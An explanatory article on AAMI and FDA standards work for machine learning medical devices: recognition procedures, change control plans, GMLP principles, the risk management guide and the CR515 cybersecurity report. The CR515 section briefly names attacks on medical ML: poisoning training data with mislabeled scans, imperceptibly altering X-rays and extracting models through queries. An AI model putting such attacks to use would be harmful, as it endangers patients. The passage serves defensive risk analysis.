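# AAMI and the FDA on standards for AI-enabled medical devices

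## What AAMI and the FDA each do, and how a voluntary document gains regulatory weight

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US nonprofit founded in 1967, develops voluntary standards and guidance for medical devices. Its documents cover topics such as sterilization, the electrical safety of hospital equipment and, more recently, software that learns from data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, decides which devices companies may sell in the United States, mostly through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). FDA employees sit on AAMI's committees, and the FDA can formally recognize a finished AAMI document, after which a manufacturer can cite it when asking permission to sell a device.

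### Learning software and the three routes to market

A machine learning-enabled medical device has at least one function that was learned from data, rather than programmed as explicit rules as in older software. A typical example is software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan. If the software serves its medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, regulators call it software as a medical device. The same kind of model can also run inside a scanner or a bedside monitor.

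Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. A 510(k) submission, the usual route for moderate-risk devices, must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains this as a comparison of intended use, technology and performance testing. De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

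The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September, of which 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. The FDA authorized 65 such devices in 2018 and 335 in 2025. These are undercounts because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) notes that the FDA itself has said the list is not comprehensive.

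Standards matter so much here partly because most AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k). In this route, the manufacturer compares its device with an older product, and the evidence is mostly test results and engineering documentation. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared AI devices in which only 1.6 percent reported data from a randomized clinical trial. With so few trials, it matters more that manufacturers and reviewers agree on how to test a model and document its risks.

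The system is also based on the assumption that a device stays more or less as it was when the FDA reviewed it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k), or a supplement if the device has premarket approval. Retraining a model can easily be such a change, because new training data can alter the software's output for the same scan. For AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs. At that pace, a company that retrained every three months and filed each time would have its next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

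The mismatch is worse for continuous learning models than for locked ones. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer installs an update. The difficulty with locked models is the number of submissions, which the FDA can now reduce by authorizing specified future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A continuous learning model alters itself as new data arrive, so two hospitals that bought the same product could be running different models a year later, and the version used on patients may soon differ from the one that reviewers examined.

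### AAMI's three kinds of document

Standards bodies have a similar problem with speed, which is partly why AAMI publishes different kinds of documents. Volunteer committees, supported by AAMI staff, write both its standards and its technical information reports (TIRs). AAMI's *Consensus body membership and structure* divides committee members into five interest categories: industry, users such as clinicians and hospitals, regulators, a general category that includes academics and patient advocates, and a category for members who fit none of the others. Most committees have two chairs, one from industry and one from outside it. Each organization gets one vote per committee, however many people it sends.

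For a standard, the committee writes a working draft, often through several rounds of comment, and then votes on it electronically. According to AAMI's *Development of consensus standards and TIRs*, the ballot generally runs for six weeks and never less than three. At least two thirds of the members must return a vote or an abstention, and at least two thirds of the votes cast must be in favor. A draft standard also goes out for public comment, and the committee must give a written reason for every technical comment it rejects. Members and unsatisfied commenters then have at least 15 days to object before AAMI's Standards Board decides on publication. The Board checks whether the committee followed the procedure and does not judge the technical content.

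A TIR goes through the same committee ballot and Board vote as a standard, but there is no public review. It can also skip the 15-day stage if nobody voted against it and the text has not changed in substance. AAMI sets no overall deadline for either kind of document. A contested TIR needs at least ten weeks after the draft is finished, to allow for a normal ballot, the 15-day stage and the Board's two-week vote. Answering comments takes additional time, and neither that nor the drafting has a fixed limit. Under AAMI's *Additional procedures for development and maintenance*, a committee must vote within five years on whether to keep a standard, while a TIR should be reviewed every three years, when the committee can start turning it into a standard.

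AAMI added the third kind, the consensus report (CR), in 2019. Jen Padberg, then AAMI's senior vice president for standards, told TechNation that the pace of technology made it hard for standards and TIRs to keep up, and that members wanted quicker guidance where data were still scarce or practice varied. A CR is based on the knowledge of a "select group of stakeholders" and does not go through the formal process used for standards. AAMI promised that CRs would be produced quickly but did not specify a timeframe. The task group for the first CR, an introduction to a family of electrical safety standards, included representatives of the FDA, manufacturers, testing laboratories and accreditation bodies.

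AAMI (2026) said in a press release that its committee on artificial intelligence chose to publish its 2025 cybersecurity guidance as a consensus report (CR) because threats were emerging too fast for a technical information report (TIR) or a standard. A CR can also later become a TIR, as AAMI's 2022 report on managing the risks of machine learning did the following year (Barbella, 2023).

### How the FDA recognizes a document

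None of these documents has any regulatory standing when AAMI publishes it. A document can gain that standing if the FDA recognizes it under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which means identifying it as a standard to which manufacturers may declare conformity in order to meet a legal requirement. Congress gave the FDA the power to recognize outside standards in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it required the agency to answer requests for recognition promptly and with reasons. The FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) describes the procedure.

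1. Any interested party may ask. The request names the document, proposes the types of device to which it should apply, and gives a scientific, technical or regulatory basis. The FDA estimates the work at one hour.
2. CDRH acknowledges the request and assigns a contact person. The agency then has 60 calendar days from receipt to decide.
3. The FDA recognizes the whole document, recognizes part of it, or declines. In a partial recognition it lists the clauses it leaves out and explains why.
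4. A document that succeeds gets a recognition number and an information sheet with its scope and the FDA's rationale. One that fails goes into a separate public database of non-recognized standards.
5. Recognition becomes official when the FDA publishes its list in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which it does at least once a year. The online database usually runs ahead of the printed list.

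Entries in that database are short. For example, the FDA lists AAMI's 2017 document on readiness checks for radiation therapy as number 12-307 (12 stands for radiology), and gives its entry date as December 4, 2017 and its extent of recognition as "Complete."

The FDA generally declines to recognize a standard whose methods are scientifically unacceptable or technically infeasible, or that conflicts with the law, the agency's published policies or a standard it already recognizes. It may also refuse one that would hinder trade or innovation.

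In principle, the process behind a document also matters to the FDA, which considers standards from bodies whose procedures are open and balanced, provide due process and appeals, and end in general agreement. AAMI's full standards fit this description well. Its consensus reports (CRs) fit it less well because a selected group writes them, and the FDA's guidance does not discuss such documents. The agency has still recognized CRs on machine learning, so the label "recognized consensus standard" is a poor guide to how many people had a chance to object to a document.

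The FDA can also stop recognizing a standard, usually because the standards body has issued a new edition. The FDA then recognizes the new edition and drops the old one, sometimes after a transition period in which manufacturers may use either. In August 2026, for example, it still listed both the 2015 and 2023 editions of a dye test for leaks in sterile packaging. The agency can also withdraw recognition outright if it concludes that a standard is no longer appropriate for meeting a requirement. Neither step affects the legal status of devices already on the market.

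### What recognition is worth to a manufacturer

Recognition lets a company submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the recognized standard. 24x7's *FDA Officially Recognizes 13 AAMI Standards* repeats AAMI's statement that a declaration "may reduce" the supporting test documentation in a premarket submission. If the FDA already accepts a test method, the company doesn't have to justify the method again and can often leave out the full test report.

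The declaration covers only what the standard covers, so the manufacturer still has to show in its submission substantial equivalence, or safety and effectiveness, on everything else. The FDA can ask for the underlying data, and a false declaration violates the Act. A company may also ignore the recognized standard and make its case some other way, including with a standard the FDA has never recognized.

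A further limit applies to most of AAMI's work on AI. A company can use a declaration to attest to the result of a dye test on a sterile pouch, but a guide to thinking through the risks of a machine learning model produces no such result. Conforming to the guide means that the company followed a process and considered certain hazards, and a reviewer will probably still want to see what it found. The saving is likely smaller than for a laboratory test method, though a shared checklist does make the reviewer's questions easier to predict.

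A standard becomes legally binding when the FDA incorporates it into a regulation. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Manufacturers covered by the regulation must now meet that edition. The FDA made the change through a full rulemaking. It proposed the rule in 2022, finalized it in 2024 and gave companies two years to adapt, whereas a decision on recognition takes 60 days. No AAMI document on machine learning is binding in this way.

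### FDA staff on AAMI's committees

The FDA also takes part much earlier, while an AAMI committee is still writing a document. Government employees join AAMI committees in the regulatory interest category. Like any other organization, the FDA can appoint one voting representative to a committee, an alternate who votes if the representative does not, and up to six nonvoting participants. A regulator can also serve as the non-industry chair.

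Circular A-119, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets the general policy for federal participation in standards work. The FDA also takes its criteria for a consensus body from this circular. Federal representatives may join fully in technical debate and vote at each stage, unless the law or their own agency forbids it. They should not take positions that conflict with their agency's established views. The FDA's own regulation, 21 CFR 10.95, encourages employees to join outside standards work that is in the public interest, but they need the agency's approval first.

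The circular also states that an agency's participation does not imply that it agrees with or endorses a committee's decisions. Because the FDA has only one vote and approval requires two-thirds, AAMI can publish a text to which the FDA's representative objected. CDRH decides separately, after publication, whether to recognize the text, and it can leave out a clause that an FDA employee voted for.

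The two are related, though. An FDA engineer who reads a committee's drafts can raise problems while they are still easy to fix, and a committee that hopes the FDA will recognize its standard has good reason to listen. AAMI can also influence the FDA. *AdvaMed and AAMI Weigh FDA Draft Guidance on Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Brennan, 2018) reports that AAMI was among the organizations that asked the FDA for more detail on its draft recognition procedure.

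## Joint workshops, the FDA's first proposals and Good Machine Learning Practice, 2018 to 2021

AAMI and the FDA first worked together on machine learning in the autumn of 2018, two years before AAMI had a committee on the subject. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, had started a project on AI in healthcare with the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). AAMI joined as BSI's American partner, and FDA experts took part.

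### The 2018 workshops and the first position paper

BSI and AAMI held one workshop in London in September and another in Washington in October. In London the participants listed the problems that AI creates for device makers and regulators. In Washington they worked on terminology and on how existing standards matched up with internationally agreed safety principles. *The emergence of artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms in healthcare* (2019), by Rowley, Turpin and Walton of BSI, reports the results and mentions the FDA's experts without naming them.

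Participants in both workshops discussed at length how to validate a model that keeps learning while in use on patients. They suggested conditional licenses for new products and a rule that manufacturers lock and declare each new version. They also thought that AI developers could use help applying ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They generally agreed that information security for AI raised no known problems beyond those of other software, but in 2025 AAMI published guidance titled *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

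In the position paper, BSI and AAMI made five recommendations, all addressed to themselves and their partners:

- create an international task force to oversee standards work on AI in healthcare;
- map the existing standards and look for gaps;
- propose a standard for terminology and categories of AI;
- propose guidance on validation, especially for continuous learning;
- write a communications and engagement plan.

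Rowley and colleagues added that the MHRA and the FDA had "a shared interest" in seeing these carried out. This was BSI's description of the FDA's position and did not commit the agency to anything. AAMI (2019) was similarly general in a July letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, writing that the project involved both regulators but that AAMI and BSI were organizing it. The two organizers intended to take the results to ISO and IEC, the main international standards organizations for medical technology.

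### The FDA's 2019 discussion paper

By then the FDA had published its own proposal, a discussion paper titled *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (April 2, 2019). According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), it was the agency's first policy document on a possible approach to devices that use AI. The FDA asked readers 18 questions and stressed that the paper was not yet even draft guidance. It also warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole proposal.

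To avoid a new submission for every retraining, the FDA proposed that a manufacturer could describe its future changes in the first one. If the agency accepted this "predetermined change control plan," the manufacturer could later make those changes and simply record them in its files. The plan had two parts:

- The SaMD Pre-Specifications state *what* the manufacturer expects to change. (SaMD is short for software as a medical device.) The FDA described them as drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original device.
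- The Algorithm Change Protocol states *how* the manufacturer will make the changes safely. It covers the collection of new data, the retraining, the performance targets that a new version must meet, and the way the company will release an update and tell users about it.

The FDA sorted software changes into three types. A change in performance does not alter the inputs or intended use, as when a retrained model finds more suspicious lesions in the same kind of mammogram. A change in inputs might let the software accept data from another company's CT scanners or use blood-oxygen readings as well as heart rate. A change in intended use gives the software's output more weight in a medical decision or extends the software to new groups of patients or a new disease.

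The FDA described intended use with a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that agrees on common guidance. The grid categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to decisions about care. Category IV carries the highest risk.

| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
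|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Guides further diagnosis or treatment | III | II | I |
| Only supplies information | II | I | I |

The grid roughly shows how far a change would move a device. In the FDA's view, a plan might cover a change from identifying early signs of a disease to helping diagnose it definitively, but it could not cover a change from monitoring how scars heal, which is non-serious, to diagnosing melanoma, which is critical.

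One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm at the onset of instability. The manufacturer's plan includes reducing false alarms without losing sensitivity. The manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as its protocol requires, then confirms on a separate data set that false alarms have fallen and sensitivity has not. It can release this version without further FDA review. In another scenario, retraining improves neither measure, but the retrained model can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but its protocol contains no method for testing predictions, so the FDA may want to review a new plan first. The agency suggested a shorter "focused review" for cases where a manufacturer needs to revise its plan but the intended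 use stays the same.

In return, manufacturers would monitor how their devices performed in real use, report to the FDA periodically and follow "good machine learning practices," or GMLP. The FDA used this term for the machine learning equivalent of good software engineering. It gave only four examples: clinically relevant data, consistent data collection, clear information for users, and separate data for training, tuning and testing. It asked readers what else to include.

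The FDA drew this scheme from IMDRF's categories, its own existing guidance and a pilot program called Pre-Cert. It did not mention the AAMI and BSI workshops as a source. According to the legal news site JD Supra (2019), the FDA received more than a hundred comments by June 3, and commenters largely urged the agency to align with groups already developing standards.

### The seven recommendations of 2020 and what became of them

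AAMI and BSI held two more workshops in 2019, one in Arlington, Virginia, and one in London. They published the results on May 5, 2020 as *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices*. AAMI (2020) said that more than 30 experts had contributed. The list of participants includes one FDA employee, Kathryn Drzewiecki of the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, with a note below it that taking part did not amount to endorsement. The four authors came from AAMI, BSI and the manufacturer Philips.

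They repeated the FDA's three types of change almost unchanged. They also accepted the FDA's main idea, that a developer could specify planned changes in advance if it had methods for controlling the risks, though they expected limits on the extent of such changes. But they did not develop the two parts of the FDA's plan further, and none of their recommendations is about planned changes.

They paid more attention to data quality. One of their examples was a tool for identifying melanoma in photographs of moles. Stanford researchers had tested the tool, which had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer.

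Their seven recommendations had very different fates.

1. *Agree on terminology for medical AI with IMDRF and other regulators.* IMDRF published key terms for machine learning-enabled devices in 2022, and regulators still relied on them in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025).
2. *IMDRF should set up a working group on AI.* Such a group existed by January 2021, when the agency reported taking part in it in the FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021). It is unclear whether AAMI and BSI's recommendation had any influence on this.
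3. *Map existing standards to IMDRF's Essential Principles of safety and performance.* AAMI had written ten months earlier, in its July 2019 letter, that it was completing such a map. Neither organization appears to have published it.
4. *Develop guidance on data quality.* AAMI does not appear to have produced any. In IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft, regulators instead cite ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality for AI in general.
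5. *Establish common criteria for evaluating AI before a health system deploys it.* AAMI and BSI issued no joint document of this kind, although BSI published a British standard on the subject, BS 30440, in 2023.
6. *Develop guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical AI.* This led directly to AAMI's 2022 report on machine learning risks, as the foreword and introduction to BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) confirm.
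7. *Develop guidance on validation and on alternatives such as "excellence assessments."* No AAMI guide on validation seems to have followed, and the FDA abandoned the program behind the assessments.

That program was Pre-Cert, which the FDA had launched as a pilot in July 2017. The agency would first assess a company's quality culture and development practices. If the company did well, the FDA would review its products more lightly and rely more on monitoring after sale. AAMI and BSI liked the idea because a biased validation study can make a model look better than it is, and evidence that the company develops software carefully would be a second safeguard.

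The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains why this did not work. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies would have required approval from the White House budget office, so the FDA stopped at nine. It could use the approach formally only for De Novo submissions, which left few products to test. Any special requirements it set for such a product would also have applied to competitors' equivalent devices, even if those companies were not in the pilot. The FDA also could not make participants provide information that the law did not already require.

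The appraisals were also hard to use. When FDA staff tested them on past submissions, they found that a reviewer needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report, because a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. The FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing authority and that a new system would need legislation. It ended the pilot in September 2022, so an AAMI guide to excellence assessments would have had no FDA program to support.

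### AAMI's AI committee and the FDA's action plan

On November 10, 2020, AAMI (2020) announced a new standards committee on AI, with representatives of BSI, the FDA and developers of machine learning. The committee was to write the guidance that the May paper had called for. BSI had a parallel committee, and the two pooled their experts to draft the risk management guide first. Pat Baird of Philips, who wrote the May paper with three others, co-chaired AAMI's committee, according to TechNation.

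For the FDA, a place on the committee that was to write the guidance was a closer form of involvement than attending a workshop.

Two months later, on January 12, 2021, the FDA released a five-part action plan in response to comments on the 2019 discussion paper. The agency had already tried out the central idea, the predetermined change control plan. In February 2020 it authorized the first heart ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person doing the scan, and the manufacturer had included such a plan.

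1. The FDA would update the 2019 framework and issue draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, with 2021 as the target.
2. It would encourage the many groups working on GMLP to harmonize their efforts.
3. It would promote transparency for patients and other users, starting with a public workshop on labeling. A patient advisory committee had discussed trust in AI devices in October 2020.
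4. It would support research on detecting and reducing bias and on making models robust, together with the University of California San Francisco, Stanford and Johns Hopkins.
5. It would work with volunteers on pilots for monitoring how devices perform in real use.

In the second part, the FDA listed seven groups it worked with on GMLP, including the AAMI/BSI initiative. The FDA wrote that it "participates in" this initiative, and used similar words for its part in IMDRF's working group and in three "collaborative communities," on AI, pathology and eye imaging. But it wrote that it "maintains liaisons" to the other two groups, which were the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) P2801 working group on AI medical devices and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards in general.

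AAMI described the relationship a little differently in its 2021 TechNation article *FDA Debuts Plans for Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Software*, writing that "the FDA is having liaisons participate" in AAMI's AI committee as part of the action plan. AAMI repeated the point in a later TechNation article.

A liaison in standards work usually carries information between two organizations and has no vote, but the FDA's own phrase suggests fuller involvement. AAMI's account also gives the plan too much credit, because FDA experts had taken part in the project since 2018 and the committee had FDA representatives two months before the plan came out. The plan added a promise to deepen such work, in AAMI's project and the six others. Neither account shows how much of AAMI's text came from the FDA's people, although AAMI said they were helping to develop the risk management guide.

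### The ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten GMLP principles on October 27, 2021, in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. IMDRF issued a revised version on January 27, 2025.

| | The 2021 principle | Main changes in IMDRF's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use expertise from several disciplines throughout the product's life | Puts a clear understanding of the device's intended use first |
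| 2 | Follow good software engineering and security practices | Adds device design, reproducibility and ethical use of patient data |
| 3 | Use study participants and data that represent the intended patients | Adds gender, location and medical condition to the characteristics to consider, and extends the principle to monitoring data |
| 4 | Keep training data independent of test data | Adds external validation in proportion to risk |
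| 5 | Use the best available methods to establish the reference answers for training and testing | Asks for a reference suited to the device's use, with documented reasons for the choice |
| 6 | Fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use | Covers the choice of model as well as its design |
| 7 | Where a person is involved, assess the person and the AI as a team | Adds overreliance, user error and foreseeable misuse |
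| 8 | Test under clinically relevant conditions | Little change |
| 9 | Give users clear, essential information | Adds benefits, risks, study methods and the timing of updates |
| 10 | Monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining | Matches the amount of monitoring to the risk |

The principles include all four of the FDA's 2019 examples of GMLP in some form, but they are very short and contain no test methods or thresholds. Under the fourth principle, for instance, developers should look for hidden links between training and test data, such as shared patients, hospitals or equipment. If scans of the same patient are in both sets, the model can score well partly because it was trained on that patient's scans. But the principle includes no method for finding such links and no standard for proving that a developer has removed them.

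The three regulators expected others to fill in such details. They wrote that IMDRF, international standards organizations and other collaborative bodies could advance GMLP through research, educational tools, international harmonization and consensus standards, and that the results might then inform regulation. IMDRF's 2025 version strengthened the invitation by describing the principles as "a call to action" to standards organizations and regulators. Neither version names AAMI.

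IMDRF also added a passage on generative AI, warning that a manufacturer may build its device on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that another company developed and controls. The performance of such a device may also be harder to measure.

In its 2021 article in TechNation, AAMI said that it and BSI were developing further guidance based on the 2020 paper, and gave "a new Good Machine Learning Practice" as an example. No such guide appears to have come out by December 2026. In its April 2026 draft, IMDRF applies the GMLP principles to each stage of a device's life and cites AAMI's 2023 report on risk management, but no AAMI document on GMLP. AAMI may have dropped the idea because the regulators published their own principles later in 2021, though it does not seem to have given a reason. Its reports on risk management and cybersecurity do cover two of the subjects in the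 second principle.

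## From AAMI guidance to FDA-recognized documents, 2021 to 2026

AAMI and BSI's guide to managing the risks of machine learning has gone through four versions since 2021. The FDA recognized the 2022 version, a consensus report (CR), but does not appear to have recognized the 2023 and 2026 versions. The FDA has also recognized a second AAMI report on machine learning, published in 2025, which covers cybersecurity.

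### The risk management guide, from draft to international document

BSI issued a draft for comment in 2021. At AAMI, a small task force of the AI committee wrote the text, and the full committee and BSI's risk analysts reviewed it. The committee then approved it as CR34971:2022, a guide to using ISO 14971 for AI and machine learning. Pat Baird, the committee's co-chair, told TechNation that the group had searched the literature for failures of machine learning in other industries. The group modeled the layout on ISO guidance for laboratory tests so that ISO 14971 users would find it familiar.

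The FDA recognized the report around the turn of 2023. TechNation reported that, according to AAMI, this was the first AI-focused document the agency had recognized. FDA staff had helped develop the report. The formal notice came several months later, when the FDA listed the report in the Federal Register (2023) as number 13-124 (13 stands for software and informatics), effective August 2, 2023. The online entry probably dates from December 19, 2022, as do the entries for other documents on the same list. Neither the notice nor AAMI's announcement mentions any clause that the FDA left out of its recognition.

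AAMI and BSI then put the same text through their more formal procedures. AAMI issued it as a technical information report (TIR), TIR34971:2023, and BSI as a British Standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, which took effect on May 31, 2023. In a press release, AAMI (2023) said the content was substantively the same as the CR's but that the new designations "carry more weight."

That extra weight does not seem to have mattered to the FDA. The agency published six lists after the one with the CR, starting with the Federal Register notice of August 2023, and none of them added the TIR. The FDA does recognize other TIRs. *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2025), one of the six lists, replaced an old edition of AAMI's TIR on agile software development with the 2023 edition. Perhaps nobody asked the FDA to update its entry for the machine learning guide. A manufacturer loses little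 by citing the 2022 report, because the technical content is the same.

AAMI and BSI always meant the guide to become an international document, as BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee responsible for ISO 14971 put a final draft of the international version to a vote from August to November 2025. In 2026, ISO prepared a second final draft, then published the document as ISO/TS 24971-2 on June 17.

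ISO made larger changes than AAMI had made between its own two versions. ISO's draft, *Medical devices* (2025), added an annex explaining bias and dropped the annex on staff qualifications. The published version has a narrower scope. The abstract of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which the draft's scope did not exclude.

| Document | Date | FDA recognition |
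|---|---|---|
| BSI draft for comment | 2021 | None |
| AAMI CR34971 | 2022 | No. 13-124, online around the turn of 2023, formal notice August 2, 2023 |
| AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971 | May 2023 | None found |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | June 17, 2026 | None found |
| AAMI CR515 (cybersecurity) | 2025 | No. 13-153, "Complete," online December 22, 2025, formal notice February 19, 2026 |

### What the guide adds to ISO 14971

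Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong with a device, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, decides whether that risk is acceptable, reduces it where necessary, and keeps checking after the device is on sale. The machine learning guide leaves this process and its requirements unchanged, but Baird said "there are new ways to fail."

Most of the new material belongs to the early step in which the manufacturer asks which features of the device could affect safety. This step takes up about six of the 15 or so pages of main text in the 2023 edition. The guide covers five areas:

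- **Data management.** A manufacturer needs to know where its training data came from and whether the labels are right. Wrong labels teach the model wrong answers.
- **Bias.** A model can perform worse for some patients than for others, or learn a coincidence in the data. BSI and AAMI give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.
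- **Storage, security and privacy.** Training a model can require large collections of patient data, which someone could steal or alter.
- **Overtrust.** Clinicians may come to accept the device's output without checking it.
- **Adaptive systems.** A model that keeps learning can change after release, and its surroundings can change even if the model does not. Baird's advice was to expect changes in data and cloud services that the manufacturer does not control, and to build the means of responding in advance.

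In an annex on autonomy, BSI and AAMI suggest how to adapt IMDRF's risk categories to devices that act with less human involvement. ISO was more cautious about such devices. BSI and AAMI had written that a learning system might change its own outputs with reduced clinician oversight or none. In ISO's 2025 draft, a device may choose a treatment and carry it out without direct action by the user, "but only with human oversight."

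Another annex in the AAMI and BSI versions covers the qualifications of the device's developers. Baird said that many failures reported in the literature happened because the developers had data but did not understand how people would use the product.

### An invented example: a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients a year, of whom 200 have a collapsed lung. The software finds 90 percent of these cases and misses 20. The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images have slightly different contrast, and the software finds only 80 percent of cases on these images. If the hospital takes all its X-rays on the new scanner, the software misses 40 cases a year.

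The company could easily have missed this before release. If only a tenth of the collapsed lungs in its test data came from the new type of scanner, the tool would have found 89 percent overall, almost the same as 90. The company would have seen the problem only by calculating the result for each scanner separately.

The 2023 guide has a table of examples that connect a hazard to the harm it can cause and to possible risk controls. For the X-ray tool, such an entry might look like this:

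| Step | X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool reports no collapsed lung when there is one |
| Sequence of events | The company trained the tool on images from older scanners, the hospital changes scanner, and the doctor relies on the tool |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a collapsed lung goes untreated |
| Harm | Breathing difficulty, or death if pressure builds up in the chest |
| Possible risk controls | Retrain on images from the new scanner, block results from untested scanners, list the tested scanners in the instructions |

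A case that the tool misses does not always lead to harm, because a doctor also looks at the image. Suppose doctors who read carefully catch three quarters of the tool's misses. The number of patients whom both overlook then rises from 5 to 10 when the scanner changes. If the doctors have come to trust the tool too much and catch only half of its misses, the number rises to 20. In this example, overtrust doubles the number of overlooked patients, just as the scanner change does, and the company would not find the overtrust by testing the software alone.

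The company now has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets the threshold in advance. If the risk is too high, the standard gives an order of preference for reducing it: safer design first, then protective measures, then information for users. Retraining on images from the new scanner is a design change. As a protective measure, the software could read the scanner's model from the image file and withhold its result if the company had never tested that model. A line in the instructions is the weakest control because busy staff may never read it.

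A control can also create a new risk, which the company must then assess. The company might get back to 90 percent on the new scanner by making the tool more sensitive, but that would also cause more false alarms. If the tool wrongly flags 10 percent of the 9,800 patients without a collapsed lung instead of 5 percent, false alarms double from 490 to 980. Doctors who see that many may start to ignore the alarms.

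Monitoring after release also has to cover more than the number of alerts. On the old scanner, the tool raised 670 alerts a year, 180 of them correct. On the new one, before any fix, it raises 650, 160 of them correct. A company that only counted alerts would see a 3 percent drop and probably ignore it. To notice that missed cases had doubled, it would have to compare the tool's results with the patients' final diagnoses.

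### The 2025 report on cybersecurity

In 2018, participants in the BSI and AAMI workshops saw no security problem specific to AI. But security was one of the five areas in the 2022 report, and in the 2023 edition BSI and AAMI listed cybersecurity among the risks that are "elevated with or unique to" machine learning devices. In 2025, AAMI published a separate report on the subject, CR515.

According to AAMI, CR515 covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. Some well-known attacks on machine learning show why these stages matter. An attacker could add mislabeled scans to the training data so that the model misses a certain disease. Someone could also change the model's answer by altering an X-ray in ways a doctor would not notice. An outsider may be able to copy a model, or work out facts about the patients in its training data, by sending it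 many queries. None of these attacks requires a flaw in the program's code, so a company that only searched its code for flaws could miss all of them.

AAMI chose the CR format for speed. Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, told Arnett, editor of the hospital technology magazine 24x7, that AAMI had no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a TIR or a full standard, but that further changes in the field might make this necessary.

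The FDA added CR515 to its online database on December 22, 2025, and formally announced the recognition on February 19, 2026, in its *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026). The database lists the extent of recognition as "Complete."

Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser whom Arnett also interviewed, called CR515 "a valuable list of considerations." But he complained that it does not make clear how its advice fits into a company's software development process, so companies may interpret it differently. Device makers already organize that process around IEC 62304, a standard for the software life cycle, and IEC 81001-5-1, which sets out security activities for each stage of the cycle. Henry would use IEC 81001-5-1 as the basis and add points from CR515 where they apply. The FDA recognizes both documents, so a company that follows this advice can cite both.

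### What a declaration of conformity can mean here

The machine learning guide's wording limits what a declaration of conformity to it can prove. BSI and AAMI phrased their recommendations with "should," and BSI warns readers not to quote the guide as a specification. The maker of the X-ray tool could truthfully declare that it had followed the guide even if the tool missed a fifth of collapsed lungs on the new scanner, as long as the company had examined the problem and judged the risk acceptable. An FDA reviewer would still need the test results for each scanner to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

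AAMI answers that recognized standards make the approval process "faster, simpler, and more consistent," as Williams told Arnett, and that following them helps a manufacturer show that its device is safe and effective. He was speaking of recognized standards in general, not these two reports. The FDA claimed less when it recognized the 2022 report, calling it "appropriate for meeting requirements for medical devices," which does not mean that following the report is enough to meet them.

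Recognition may matter more by influencing what reviewers ask. Henry said he had seen the FDA cite recognized standards, or copy text from them, in letters about deficient submissions and in inspection findings. He expected companies would have to show how they had considered CR515, even though the FDA officially treats it as optional. If he is right, recognition could add to a company's work as well as reduce it. But this is one consultant's experience with recognized standards in general, and he gave no example involving either AI report.

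There is little other evidence of use in submissions. Neither AAMI nor the FDA appears to have published a count of submissions that cite the reports, or data on whether such submissions went faster. Henry also told hospitals not to expect companies to cite CR515 in the documents they hand over. He suggested asking which threats the company had modeled, what it had assumed about incoming data, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update. There is better evidence of influence on other documents. IMDRF's April 2026 draft cites the 2023 edition of the risk guide, and ISO built its own version on the same structure.

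### Whether a fast report deserves the same listing

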